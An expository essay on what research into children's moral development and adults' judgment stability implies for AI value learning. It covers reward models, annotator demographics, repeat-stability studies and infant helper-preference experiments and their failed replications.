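# What Children's Moral Development Shows about the Stability of Values That AI Learns from People

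## How AI learns values from people, and how children's moral judgments are studied

Value learning means using people's choices, ratings or statements to infer what an AI system should aim at or respect. Developers of chatbots depend on it because nobody knows how to specify in code what makes an answer considerate or a request wrong to fulfil. The people whose judgments they collect are nearly all adults with many years of schooling. Developmental psychologists, who study how minds change from infancy onwards, have spent about a century investigating how such adults come by their moral judgments, including what toddlers already find wrong and what shifts later with age, culture or school. The two fields rarely interact, but they share the problem of telling widely held values from those particular to one group. Some of what an AI system learns from its annotators may be common to people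 of every age and society, and some may be peculiar to educated adults of the 2020s. The usual training data doesn't label which values belong to which category.

### Three routes from human judgment to AI system

The most familiar way for AI to learn values from people is through comparisons. A language model, a program trained to produce text by predicting the next word, generates several answers to one request, and a paid worker called an annotator picks the best one. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five large developers have published about this work, describes two early versions. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave up to 36 comparisons. Anthropic's annotators chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose which one to continue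 with.

Annotators can only ever compare a tiny share of possible answers, so developers train a reward model: a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two options people would prefer. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

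P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that A will win 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Reinforcement learning then uses trial and error to make the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

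Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. Comparisons alone can therefore record that one answer was less bad than the other, but not that both were wrong. The formula also treats every choice as a noisy reading of one underlying strength per answer. A 73% share for A produces the same score gap whether all the annotators waver or 73 in 100 would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. For moral questions, that distinction is important information to lose. Cleaning the data can lose more. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three that agreed best. If even those were far apart, they dropped the item, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is sensible for code and science, which make up about a third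 of their dataset, but moral questions on which people persistently disagree would be among the first items removed.

People's choices between answers follow the gap in the answers' scores, at least loosely. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate criteria for good answers to contested requests and to add their own. They then scored new answers by those criteria. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants chose the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and they chose it more often as the gap widened, following a fitted Bradley-Terry logistic curve. The scores came from written criteria, not a trained reward model, so the result supports the general idea more than any particular system.

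AI can also learn values from what people do, rather than from their answers to questions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system takes a record of behaviour and infers the goals that would make it sensible. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes learning by imitating one expert from learning from large records of many people's conduct. Both assume that people act well by their own standards. But a commuter who walks past a collapsed stranger without noticing him leaves the same record as one who does not care. Gabriel's more fundamental objection is that even a perfect account of what people do and believe would not settle whether they are right, and someone would still have to decide whose behaviour to learn from.

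Developers can also start from written principles. They draft a list of rules, a model generates answers that follow it, and training contrasts these with answers that ignore it. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI, and Chalkidis notes that the constitution for its Claude models drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The people who draft and revise the rules, mostly the developers themselves, supply the human judgment. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve more people. The company compared rankings from the same thousand or so participants with those of a model that applied its rulebook, the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes to the rules after internal review. This approach overlaps with learning from human preferences, because the model that applied the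 Model Spec had itself been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

### Who supplies the judgments

The public knows very little about the annotators behind the leading commercial models. Chalkidis found ages, degrees and countries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators only in papers from 2022. OpenAI then used 40 contractors, 53% in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States. Around 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The documents Chalkidis surveyed contain no such figures for the GPT and Claude models that followed.

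Open datasets provide more information about their annotators. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in five countries during 2025 and published information about who they were.

| Country | Annotators | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over | Post-secondary graduate or beyond | Secondary school at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
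| Brazil | 703 | 51.2% | 7.8% | 74.1% | 16.6% |
| France | 505 | 44.8% | 7.7% | 77.4% | 6.5% |
| India | 1,192 | 74.0% | 4.2% | 81.7% | 14.9% |
| Italy | 531 | 48.4% | 8.9% | 74.5% | 15.8% |
| United States | 672 | 41.8% | 12.2% | 77.1% | 8.2% |

Zhang and colleagues had asked their recruiting firm to match the users of generative AI in each country, including by education, and ran a second wave to find groups the first had missed. This was difficult because annotators needed enough English to read the instructions and explain their choices, crowdworkers tend to be well educated anyway, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers assembled subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

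Other datasets are skewed in the same way. Wang and colleagues' annotators came from 77 countries or regions, but those working on science questions needed a relevant degree. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM, an earlier dataset spanning 75 countries, drew over 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain and heavily over-represented the highly educated. In research on moral questions, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) relied on 61 judges, all with at least an undergraduate degree and 44 of them from Britain, the United States or Canada.

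It is unclear how much this matters. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people choose between two courses of action in each of many everyday scenarios. Their choices varied little by nationality, age or gender, but these were the only demographics recorded, so the effect of schooling remains untested. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. People disagreed within each country, but the spread of preferences was much the same in all five. The researchers suspect that their requests, such as travel tips and help with writing, were too mundane to bring out national differences. A narrow pool of annotators may well be adequate for travel tips, but it is a weaker basis for deciding when lying is acceptable.

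Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid the recruitment problem by starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sample 2,000 respondents, preserving each country's mix of sex, age and education, and use language models to turn their answers into about 500,000 comparisons. This method includes people whom annotation platforms miss, but not children, who are almost wholly absent from value learning. The youngest age band in Zhang and colleagues' tables starts at 18, and the youngest judge of the moral dilemmas was 22. Adults also answer the Integrated Values Survey's question about which qualities a child should have, such as obedience or independence.

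### Intuition, reasoning, preference and behaviour

It is also not obvious what an annotator's choice records. A moral intuition is a judgment of right or wrong that comes quickly and without conscious reasoning, such as the immediate sense that a man kicking a dog is doing wrong. Moral reasoning is the conscious weighing of considerations to reach a judgment or defend one already made. A preference favours one option over another and need not involve right and wrong. Behaviour is what a person does. A six-year-old may feel at once that taking the bigger slice is unfair, explain why when her father asks, want the bigger slice anyway, and take it.

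Annotation mixes these. Zhang and colleagues told people to go by their own opinions and preferences, so an annotator who liked a warmer tone and one who thought the other answer immoral would have recorded the same choice. Wang and colleagues asked for a sentence or two of justification, which adds reasoning that may have come after the choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference, especially on complex and value-laden questions. If so, researchers should check whether annotators hold stable preferences before fitting models to those preferences. Stability can mean several things, from giving the same answer twice to keeping it after careful thought.

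### How researchers study children's moral judgments

Developmental psychologists have always faced this measurement problem because their youngest participants cannot talk. Researchers therefore watch where infants reach and how long they look. In the best-known design, which Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024) review in *Development of Moral Cognition*, a baby sees one puppet help a character and another hinder it, then reaches for one of the two puppets. With three-month-olds, researchers measure looking instead. Looking is harder to interpret, because researchers read a longer look as liking in a preference test but as surprise in a violation-of-expectation test, which shows infants an event that ought to surprise them. Both methods can show that a baby tells two events apart and responds to them differently. Forbes and colleagues report a continuing dispute about whether the baby thinks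 hindering is *wrong*, since liking helpers does not imply believing that anybody ought to help.

Once children can talk, researchers tell them stories and ask questions. Forbes and colleagues point out that asking a seven-year-old for views on social inequality would reveal little, and that a failure to answer would not show that the idea was beyond the child. A concrete story reveals more. Glidden, Yee and Killen (2025), in *Social and Moral Development in Childhood and Adolescence*, describe a study in which children aged four to ten joined a team in a pumpkin-growing contest. A team member gave the pumpkins more food than the rules allowed. In one version, the team member believed that nobody had fed them yet, and in the other, the team member knew that somebody had. Because only the character's knowledge changed, the researchers could see whether children cared about intention. They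 also asked about punishment and exclusion to learn what children thought should happen next.

To judge a story, however, a child has to follow the language, remember who did what, and keep track of what each character believes. Glidden and colleagues report that children who did not yet understand that another person may hold a false belief were more likely to blame someone who did harm by accident. Those children may have a harsher morality, or they may have lost track of the story. An apparent judgment that comes from the task, its wording or its memory demands is a measurement artefact, and the child's verdict alone is not enough to rule one out.

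Sharing games give children something to lose. In one experiment that Forbes and colleagues describe, German five-year-olds saw two other children, who were working with the researchers, act selfishly to deny an absent child a cereal bar. When told that the absent child was hungry, the five-year-olds ignored the example and gave the bar away. Such games show how children behave, which stories cannot, but they don't show why. A child might give out of sympathy, a sense of fairness or a wish to please the watching adult. If the child divides rewards between two other people and keeps nothing, self-interest plays no part and the result is closer to a judgment.

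In longitudinal studies, researchers observe or interview the same people repeatedly over months or years. Lawrence Kohlberg, who proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages, interviewed the same boys into adulthood, and researchers have since studied babies this way too. Forbes and colleagues describe one study that followed infants from three to 18 months and found that early differences in concern for others in distress predicted later helping. Only repeated observation can show whether a particular person changed. But it is slow, participants drop out, and answering a question once may affect how someone answers it again.

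Most researchers take the quicker course and test several age groups at one time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age from those of generation and schooling, however large the sample. Suppose that in 2026 a team gives the same story to five-year-olds and 40-year-olds, and the adults are more forgiving of an accident. The difference could reflect age, but the adults have also spent a decade or more in school, and they grew up in the 1990s with different laws, parents and media. When everyone is tested in the same year, age is determined by year of birth, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of age and generation. Schooling is almost as closely tied to age wherever the law requires children to attend. Following the same people holds their generation constant, although the world changes around them as they grow. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers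 need children of the same age who have had different amounts of it, or adults who never attended school.

Those comparisons require populations that developmental psychologists rarely study. The samples that Forbes and colleagues describe repeatedly come from places like the northeastern United States or a medium-sized German city, often from mostly White families. Evidence from children therefore broadens the range of ages studied far more than the range of societies.

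### Three accounts of moral development

Researchers disagree about where the judgments come from.

- On the nativist account, infants have an early moral sense that needs neither particular experiences of help and harm nor any teaching of right and wrong.
- On the constructivist account, children build moral concepts for themselves by making sense of their dealings with other people, especially other children.
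- On the cultural-learning account, children take over the values of their community from parents, peers and institutions.

Many psychologists now combine elements of all three accounts, which are harder to test against one another than their summaries suggest. Cultural learning most naturally predicts that the moral judgments of children in different societies will diverge as they grow up, so evidence of this would support it. Early agreement is weaker evidence because more than one account can explain it. If three-year-olds everywhere condemned hitting, a nativist would see an inborn judgment, and a constructivist would answer that three-year-olds everywhere have been hit and could have learned from it that hitting is wrong.

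## What it means for a moral judgment to be stable

If three-year-olds everywhere condemned hitting, their judgment would be stable across societies. It might still change by the time they were ten, and any one of them might give a different answer next Tuesday. Researchers call judgments stable on several quite separate grounds, so the claim means little until somebody says which kind of stability they have in mind. Value learning has to reckon with five:

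- Repeat stability: the same person gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again.
- Age stability: children, adolescents and adults give the same judgment.
- Cross-cultural stability: people raised in different societies give the same judgment.
- Stability across generations: people born decades apart give the same judgment when they reach the same age.
- Reflective stability: a judgment survives better information and careful thought.

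American opinion on interracial marriage shows how repeat stability can exist without stability across generations. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) notes that in 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against such marriages. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. This could have happened even if most of the adults of 1972 gave the same answer all their lives. Kiley and Vaisey argue that public opinion shifts mainly because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

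A judgment could also be stable across ages but not across cultures, or the reverse. People of every age in one village might think it wrong to whistle after dark, while nobody in the next valley minds. Toddlers in every country might blame a boy who spills milk by accident, while adults in every country forgive him. Age stability also describes groups, not individuals. If 70% of eight-year-olds and 70% of 30-year-olds condemn a certain lie, the two groups match, but many people may have changed their minds between those ages.

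Reflective stability is the hardest kind to measure, because researchers have to supply the information or the time to think, and then decide when a person has thought enough. Repeat stability doesn't establish it. A man may say every year for forty years that his neighbour wronged him by stealing his ladder, then change his mind when he finds the ladder behind his own shed. Repeat stability might still suggest reflective stability if people stick to opinions rooted in deeper values. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, tested this idea in two panels, surveys that question the same people repeatedly, with more than 22,000 respondents, and found no compelling evidence that stable policy opinions were substantially more principled than unstable ones.

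### Anchors and artefacts

An anchor is a judgment stable enough, in specified senses, that developers should hold learned values to it when other evidence conflicts. Suppose annotators find a cruel joke about a bereaved user funnier than a dull, kind reply, and a reward model learns to give such jokes high scores. Developers who had adopted "it is wrong to torment someone for fun" as an anchor would conclude that the annotators' comparisons were flawed. Without an anchor, they could check those comparisons only against more comparisons.

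Different AI systems need different kinds of stability. A tool for a single hospital might need only judgments that its staff and patients would keep on reflection, whereas a chatbot with users in every country also needs judgments that are stable across cultures. Stability alone does not make a judgment right, since slavery had defenders in many societies over many centuries.

Some judgments look like good candidates for anchors, or like evidence against one, because of where or how researchers collected them. A developmental artefact reflects the limits or circumstances of a person's age rather than a lasting value. The toddler's judgment that the boy is to blame for the spilled milk is an example if she blames him only because she cannot yet work out what he meant to do. A schooling artefact is a judgment, or a way of defending it, that exists because of formal education. Years of exams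 teach people to accept the premises of an invented story and to support an answer with a general rule, so an annotator may write down a principle she would never have thought of without schooling. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself.

It can take decades to tell whether children's answers reflect their moral judgment or the way they were tested. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about one well-meaning character who accidentally broke 15 cups and another who broke a single cup while misbehaving. Six- and seven-year-olds thought the one who broke 15 cups was naughtier, which looked like a feature of their stage of development. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* recounts how later researchers made the task less demanding and found that even three-year-olds could take intentions into account, so some of what had looked like childish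 morality came from the test.

Adults' moral judgments can also depend on how they are measured. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people and showed that people's judgment of which of two actions is more moral can reverse when the question is asked differently. Reward models learn mostly from side-by-side comparisons, and other formats might produce a different ranking. It is harder to say how many individuals would switch, because most research on wording gives each version to different people. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this design cannot accurately measure the size of the effect, so they gave the different versions to the same people.

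### How often adults repeat their own judgments

The most direct evidence on whether people make the same moral judgment when asked again comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only kidney available. In the second of its two studies, participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

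Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, nearly everyone preferred a patient who would gain 20 years, had a dependent and could return to work over a much heavier patient who would gain ten years, had no dependents and could not work. In the other three pairs, each patient had some considerations in their favor. For example, one patient would gain ten extra years of life, but the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

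| Repeated pair | Share of choices for the more popular patient | Average repeat stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy, 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy, 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard, 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard, 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard, 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Repeat stability here is the share of showings on which a person chose the patient they chose more often overall. It cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 60%. A figure of 86% means that roughly one answer in seven went against the person's usual choice. On the hard pairs, people's scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 chose the same patient every time on all six pairs. In the first study, which had 19 participants and simpler descriptions, stability was also about 99% for easy pairs and between 90% and 95% for the harder ones.

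Answers to the second hard pair split 53–47, which could come from individuals wavering or from people disagreeing with each other. But the same people answered up to 20 times and kept to their own choice about 86% of the time. If everyone had been wavering, that figure would have been close to 60%. Most of the split therefore came from people with different and fairly settled views.

Haste does not seem to explain why people sometimes changed their answers. On all three hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the second pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. On the hard pairs, people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal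 scores. The correlation between the gap in scores and the stability of repeated answers was 0.43.

The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and used it to predict choices between all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person on different days made the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the day-to-day difference comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices, since models of an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule matched only 89% of the time. Real inconsistency is the most likely reason for the remaining nine-point gap between 80% and 89%.

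In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. These 404 changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers split them at the median by how often their answers flipped and, separately, by how much the model that best fitted their choices changed between sessions. They classed 147 people as steady on both measures and 153 as unsteady on both.

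AI models predicted the unsteady people's choices less accurately. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. When they trained one language model on everybody's answers, the gap was five points, but that model was less accurate for both groups than the individual networks were. Predictions for the unsteady people also tended to get worse as they made more choices after training.

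Whether developers should correct for this depends on why people change. The steady participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would be a reason to trust their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone, even collected over time, cannot settle the question because they do not show people's reasons. The sessions spanned only about two weeks, and the participants were laypeople who knew the patients were hypothetical.

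In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each dilemma on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, a little below the 0.70 that psychologists often accept as adequate. About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). Still, 46% of participants did not cross the midpoint on any dilemma.

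That 14% is not directly comparable with the kidney figures. If someone picks her usual patient 86% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so people were, if anything, less consistent on the hard kidney pairs.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also wanted to know whether people had changed their minds for reasons. If they had, the new judgments should have lasted. The researchers invited everyone back for a third round, and 241 people gave usable answers. Those who had changed a judgment between the first two rounds were *more* likely to change it again by the third. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma through thought or discussion, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. The researchers concede that people are poor at reporting why they change their minds. But if most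 changes do happen without reasons, a developer who asks an annotator about a dilemma only once will get an answer that depends partly on the day.

This does not make moral opinion unusually unstable. The correlation for sacrificial dilemmas was in line with those for other moral questionnaires. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people see as having a moral basis tend to hold up against direct challenges.

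### Change over years

Two weeks is too short to show whether adults' values drift. Panel surveys cover longer periods, and three interviews with the same person are enough to separate lasting change from temporary fluctuation. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only fluctuate around a settled disposition, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

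Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 items from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, with interviews about two years apart. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change. Most of the other items showed less evidence of it, and about 40% of all items showed none.

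Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed the survey's three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and a model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. "Settled" here means that people tended to return to the same answer, even if they did not always give it.

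Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Using data from five countries, including panels that ran for decades, he found that adults do change persistently as they move through life. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the average change in his results was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the 53rd percentile. In their own analysis of 609 items from seven surveys, they set aside error and short-term fluctuation and attributed a median of 9% of the remaining variation in answers to change within people during the survey, and the rest to differences that already existed between people when it began.

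Most of these items concern politics, religion, trust and family life, so they are only indirect evidence about quick judgments of right and wrong. A panel of adults also cannot show when a disposition settled. Vaisey and Kiley think dispositions usually settle before adulthood, which would make childhood and adolescence the years to study, but a 50-year-old's views could just as well date from her thirties.

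Age and education both matter when choosing annotators. Kiley and Vaisey found that, on the items where age made a consistent difference, lasting change was mostly concentrated in people aged 30 or under. Annotators are often that young, as in Zhang and colleagues' five-country dataset, so some will have given judgments they were still forming. Edelmann and colleagues found less lasting change among college graduates than among everyone else on more than 80% of the American items, and they suggest that college makes people's views more settled. A pool of graduates might therefore look more stable than the general population, and the extra stability could itself be an effect of their schooling.

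Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 over 11 years and found that their values kept changing until late adulthood, with few differences between generations. Some other datasets show adults' values stabilizing earlier.

### Old age

Researchers who test age stability usually compare children with young adults, and may miss changes in old age. In their review *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*, Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025) report that the balance people strike between intentions and outcomes is most similar in early childhood and old age, when they attend more to what happened and less to what the person meant. Lockwood and colleagues connect this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, which people use more from late childhood into adulthood and less in old age. A developmental artefact may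 therefore arise in old age as well as in childhood.

Older people also seem to put more emphasis on rules. Psychologists call a judgment deontological when it follows a duty or rule, such as not killing, and utilitarian when it favours whatever produces the most welfare overall. Cho and Gutchess (2025), in *Age-related Differences in Moral Decision-making*, compared 65 people aged 18 to 22 with 63 aged 60 or over, and on the traditional analysis the older group was more deontological and less utilitarian. That analysis puts the two on a single scale, so it cannot show whether older people care more about rules, less about overall welfare, or both. *The Consequentialist Scale* reports that earlier studies in more than one culture mostly found the same pattern, though it also cites a few contrary findings. The effect may be small. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* describes a study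 of trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway tram, in which age predicted only 1.4% of the variation in judgments.

Different parts of a moral judgment can also change in different directions. Lu and Fung (2019), in *Moral Gain or Decay?*, gave ten stories about lying, harming and other offences to 120 people aged 22 to 75. The older participants thought the acts more wrong but punished them less, apparently because the stories made them less angry and disgusted. Whether an AI inferred that older people were stricter or more lenient would therefore depend on whether it learned from their judgments of wrongness or from their punishments.

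These comparisons tested people of different ages at one time, so they cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation. A 70-year-old who insists on rules may have done so since she was 20.

### What schooled adults alone cannot reveal

An invented example shows why this matters for value learning. People choose between two replies, one of which keeps a promise at some sacrifice. Their tendency to favour that reply is the sum of three parts: 0.2 from a core that everyone shares, 0.8 from adulthood and 0.5 from schooling. The Bradley-Terry formula takes this total as the difference in scores between the replies and gives the share of people who choose to keep the promise.

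| Group | Total weight | Share choosing the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Schooled adults | 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Unschooled adults | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Young children, not yet at school | 0.2 | 55% |

A learner that sees only schooled adults can work backwards from 82% to the total of 1.5, typically to within about 0.5 with a hundred choices and about 0.005 with a million. But the choices would be exactly the same whether the whole 1.5 came from the shared core or from schooling. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind cannot solve it. If the learner started with an assumption about how the total divides, the data would not change that assumption.

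Data from the other two groups could solve the problem. Children's choices give the core of 0.2, subtracting that from the unschooled adults' 1.0 gives 0.8 for adulthood, and subtracting 1.0 from 1.5 gives 0.5 for schooling. This works only if the parts really add up, if unschooled adults differ from schooled ones in nothing else that matters, and if the children understood the question. The last condition can easily fail. Suppose the true core were 0.6, so that 65% of children who followed the story would choose the promise, but two thirds of the children couldn't follow it and guessed. The overall share would still be about 55%, so the learner would put the core at 0.2 and mistake a widely shared value for one that people acquire in adulthood.

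Three groups are only enough to estimate the three unknown parts, so data from a fourth group, such as schoolchildren, would help test the assumptions. If the parts add up and school has its full effect early, schoolchildren's weight should be 0.7, and 67% of them should choose the promise. If only 55% did, at least one of those assumptions would be false. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the core is the true value and the rest a distortion. Adults, for example, may favour keeping promises because they have seen what happens when people break them.

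For the same reason, agreement among annotators is weak evidence that a judgment is an anchor. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer, the total weight behind it is about 3. That weight could come entirely from a core shared by all humanity, or entirely from 16 years of school that every annotator had been through. Developers would see 95% agreement in both cases, so the agreement does not favour either explanation. High agreement does show that the annotators were not guessing and that the judgment is not one person's quirk.

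Asking the same annotators again would add less information than it seems to. In the kidney studies, individuals gave the same answer 99% of the time when asked again about the pairs on which people agreed with one another 99% of the time, and both figures came from similar adults. Disagreement is also an unreliable guide, because schooling could divide people who had agreed as children. To find out which parts of a judgment people share, researchers have to ask people who differ in age, schooling and society.

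## Preferring those who help: evidence from infants and young children

Babies have had no schooling, so schooling cannot explain a judgment they share with adults. The best-known candidate for such a judgment is a preference for those who help others over those who hinder them. Accounts of this research often conflate four different things. Suppose a two-year-old sees her father drop a clothes peg and strain to reach it, while her older brother stands beside it.

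- She may expect help, and look surprised when her brother walks off.
- She may prefer helpers, and go to play with the aunt who picked up the peg, not the uncle who kicked it away.
- She may help, by fetching the peg herself.
- She may judge that people ought to help, and think her brother did wrong.

Expecting people to help, preferring those who do, helping, and judging that people ought to help can each occur without the others. For example, a pickpocket may expect tourists to help a man who has fallen over, and like them for it because it makes them easy to rob, without helping or thinking he should. Only the judgment that people ought to help is about right and wrong. Most of the evidence from infants concerns expecting help and preferring helpers.

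### The hill experiment

In Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), babies aged six and ten months watched a puppet show. A wooden shape with large eyes, the climber, tried twice to get up a steep hill and slid back down. On its third attempt, either a helper came from below and pushed it to the top, or a hinderer came from above and pushed it to the bottom. The researchers alternated these two endings until the baby's looking times dropped. This drop, called habituation, suggests that the baby has taken in the events. An experimenter then offered the baby a choice between the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

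To test whether the babies simply liked things that push upwards, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed other babies the same pushes applied to an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. The preference disappeared. They also introduced a character that neither helped nor hindered. Most babies chose the helper over this neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

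A separate test measured whether babies expected the climber to prefer the helper. The climber moved towards either the helper or the hinderer, and the researchers timed how long the babies watched. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, as if this surprised them, but six-month-olds did not. The younger babies preferred the helper themselves but showed no sign of expecting the climber to do the same.

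Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom claimed to have found "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements" in babies, but did not say that babies have a full moral sense. In the passage, which the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes in *Origins of morality, puppet show style*, they said the babies were assessing how two strangers treated each other, with nothing to gain or lose themselves. Moral judgment requires the ability to assess strangers without a personal stake, but so do nonmoral preferences, such as preferring one of two strangers because she seems more cheerful.

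Critics soon offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may like whichever character appears alongside bouncing. In the critics' version of the experiment, babies picked the hinderer if the climber bounced at the bottom. Defenders of the original finding replied that the climber's eyes in that version did not point up the hill, so babies could not tell where it was trying to go. When the defenders pointed its eyes at the summit and removed the bouncing, babies chose the helper again.

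### What happened when more laboratories tried it

Other teams got mixed results. Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, pooled the early experiments on helping, sharing and fairness. Overall, infants preferred the prosocial character, the one who acts for someone else's benefit, but there were also signs that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished.

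Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, noted two failed attempts to reproduce the preference, from 2015 and 2020, and added studies that had appeared since 2017 to Margoni and Surian's collection. Tan estimated that 58% of infants choose the prosocial character (95% confidence interval 56% to 61%), compared with 26 of 28 babies, or 93%, who chose the helper in the 2007 experiment. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 58% corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.34. Tan also calculated that a team would need 224 infants, far more than any study in the collection had tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference this weak. With samples of a dozen or two, some experiments would miss a real preference of that size and others would greatly exaggerate it.

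ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, later repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale as its fourth project. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants. The results included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their methods before they collected the data. In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In the nonsocial version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

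These percentages are possible only if at least 300 of the infants saw the social version, so the margin of error is about six percentage points or less. The experiment therefore had a good chance of detecting a 58% preference in the hill procedure, but it found no preference. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or does not exist. They limited this conclusion to the hill procedure because they did not test other kinds of helping.

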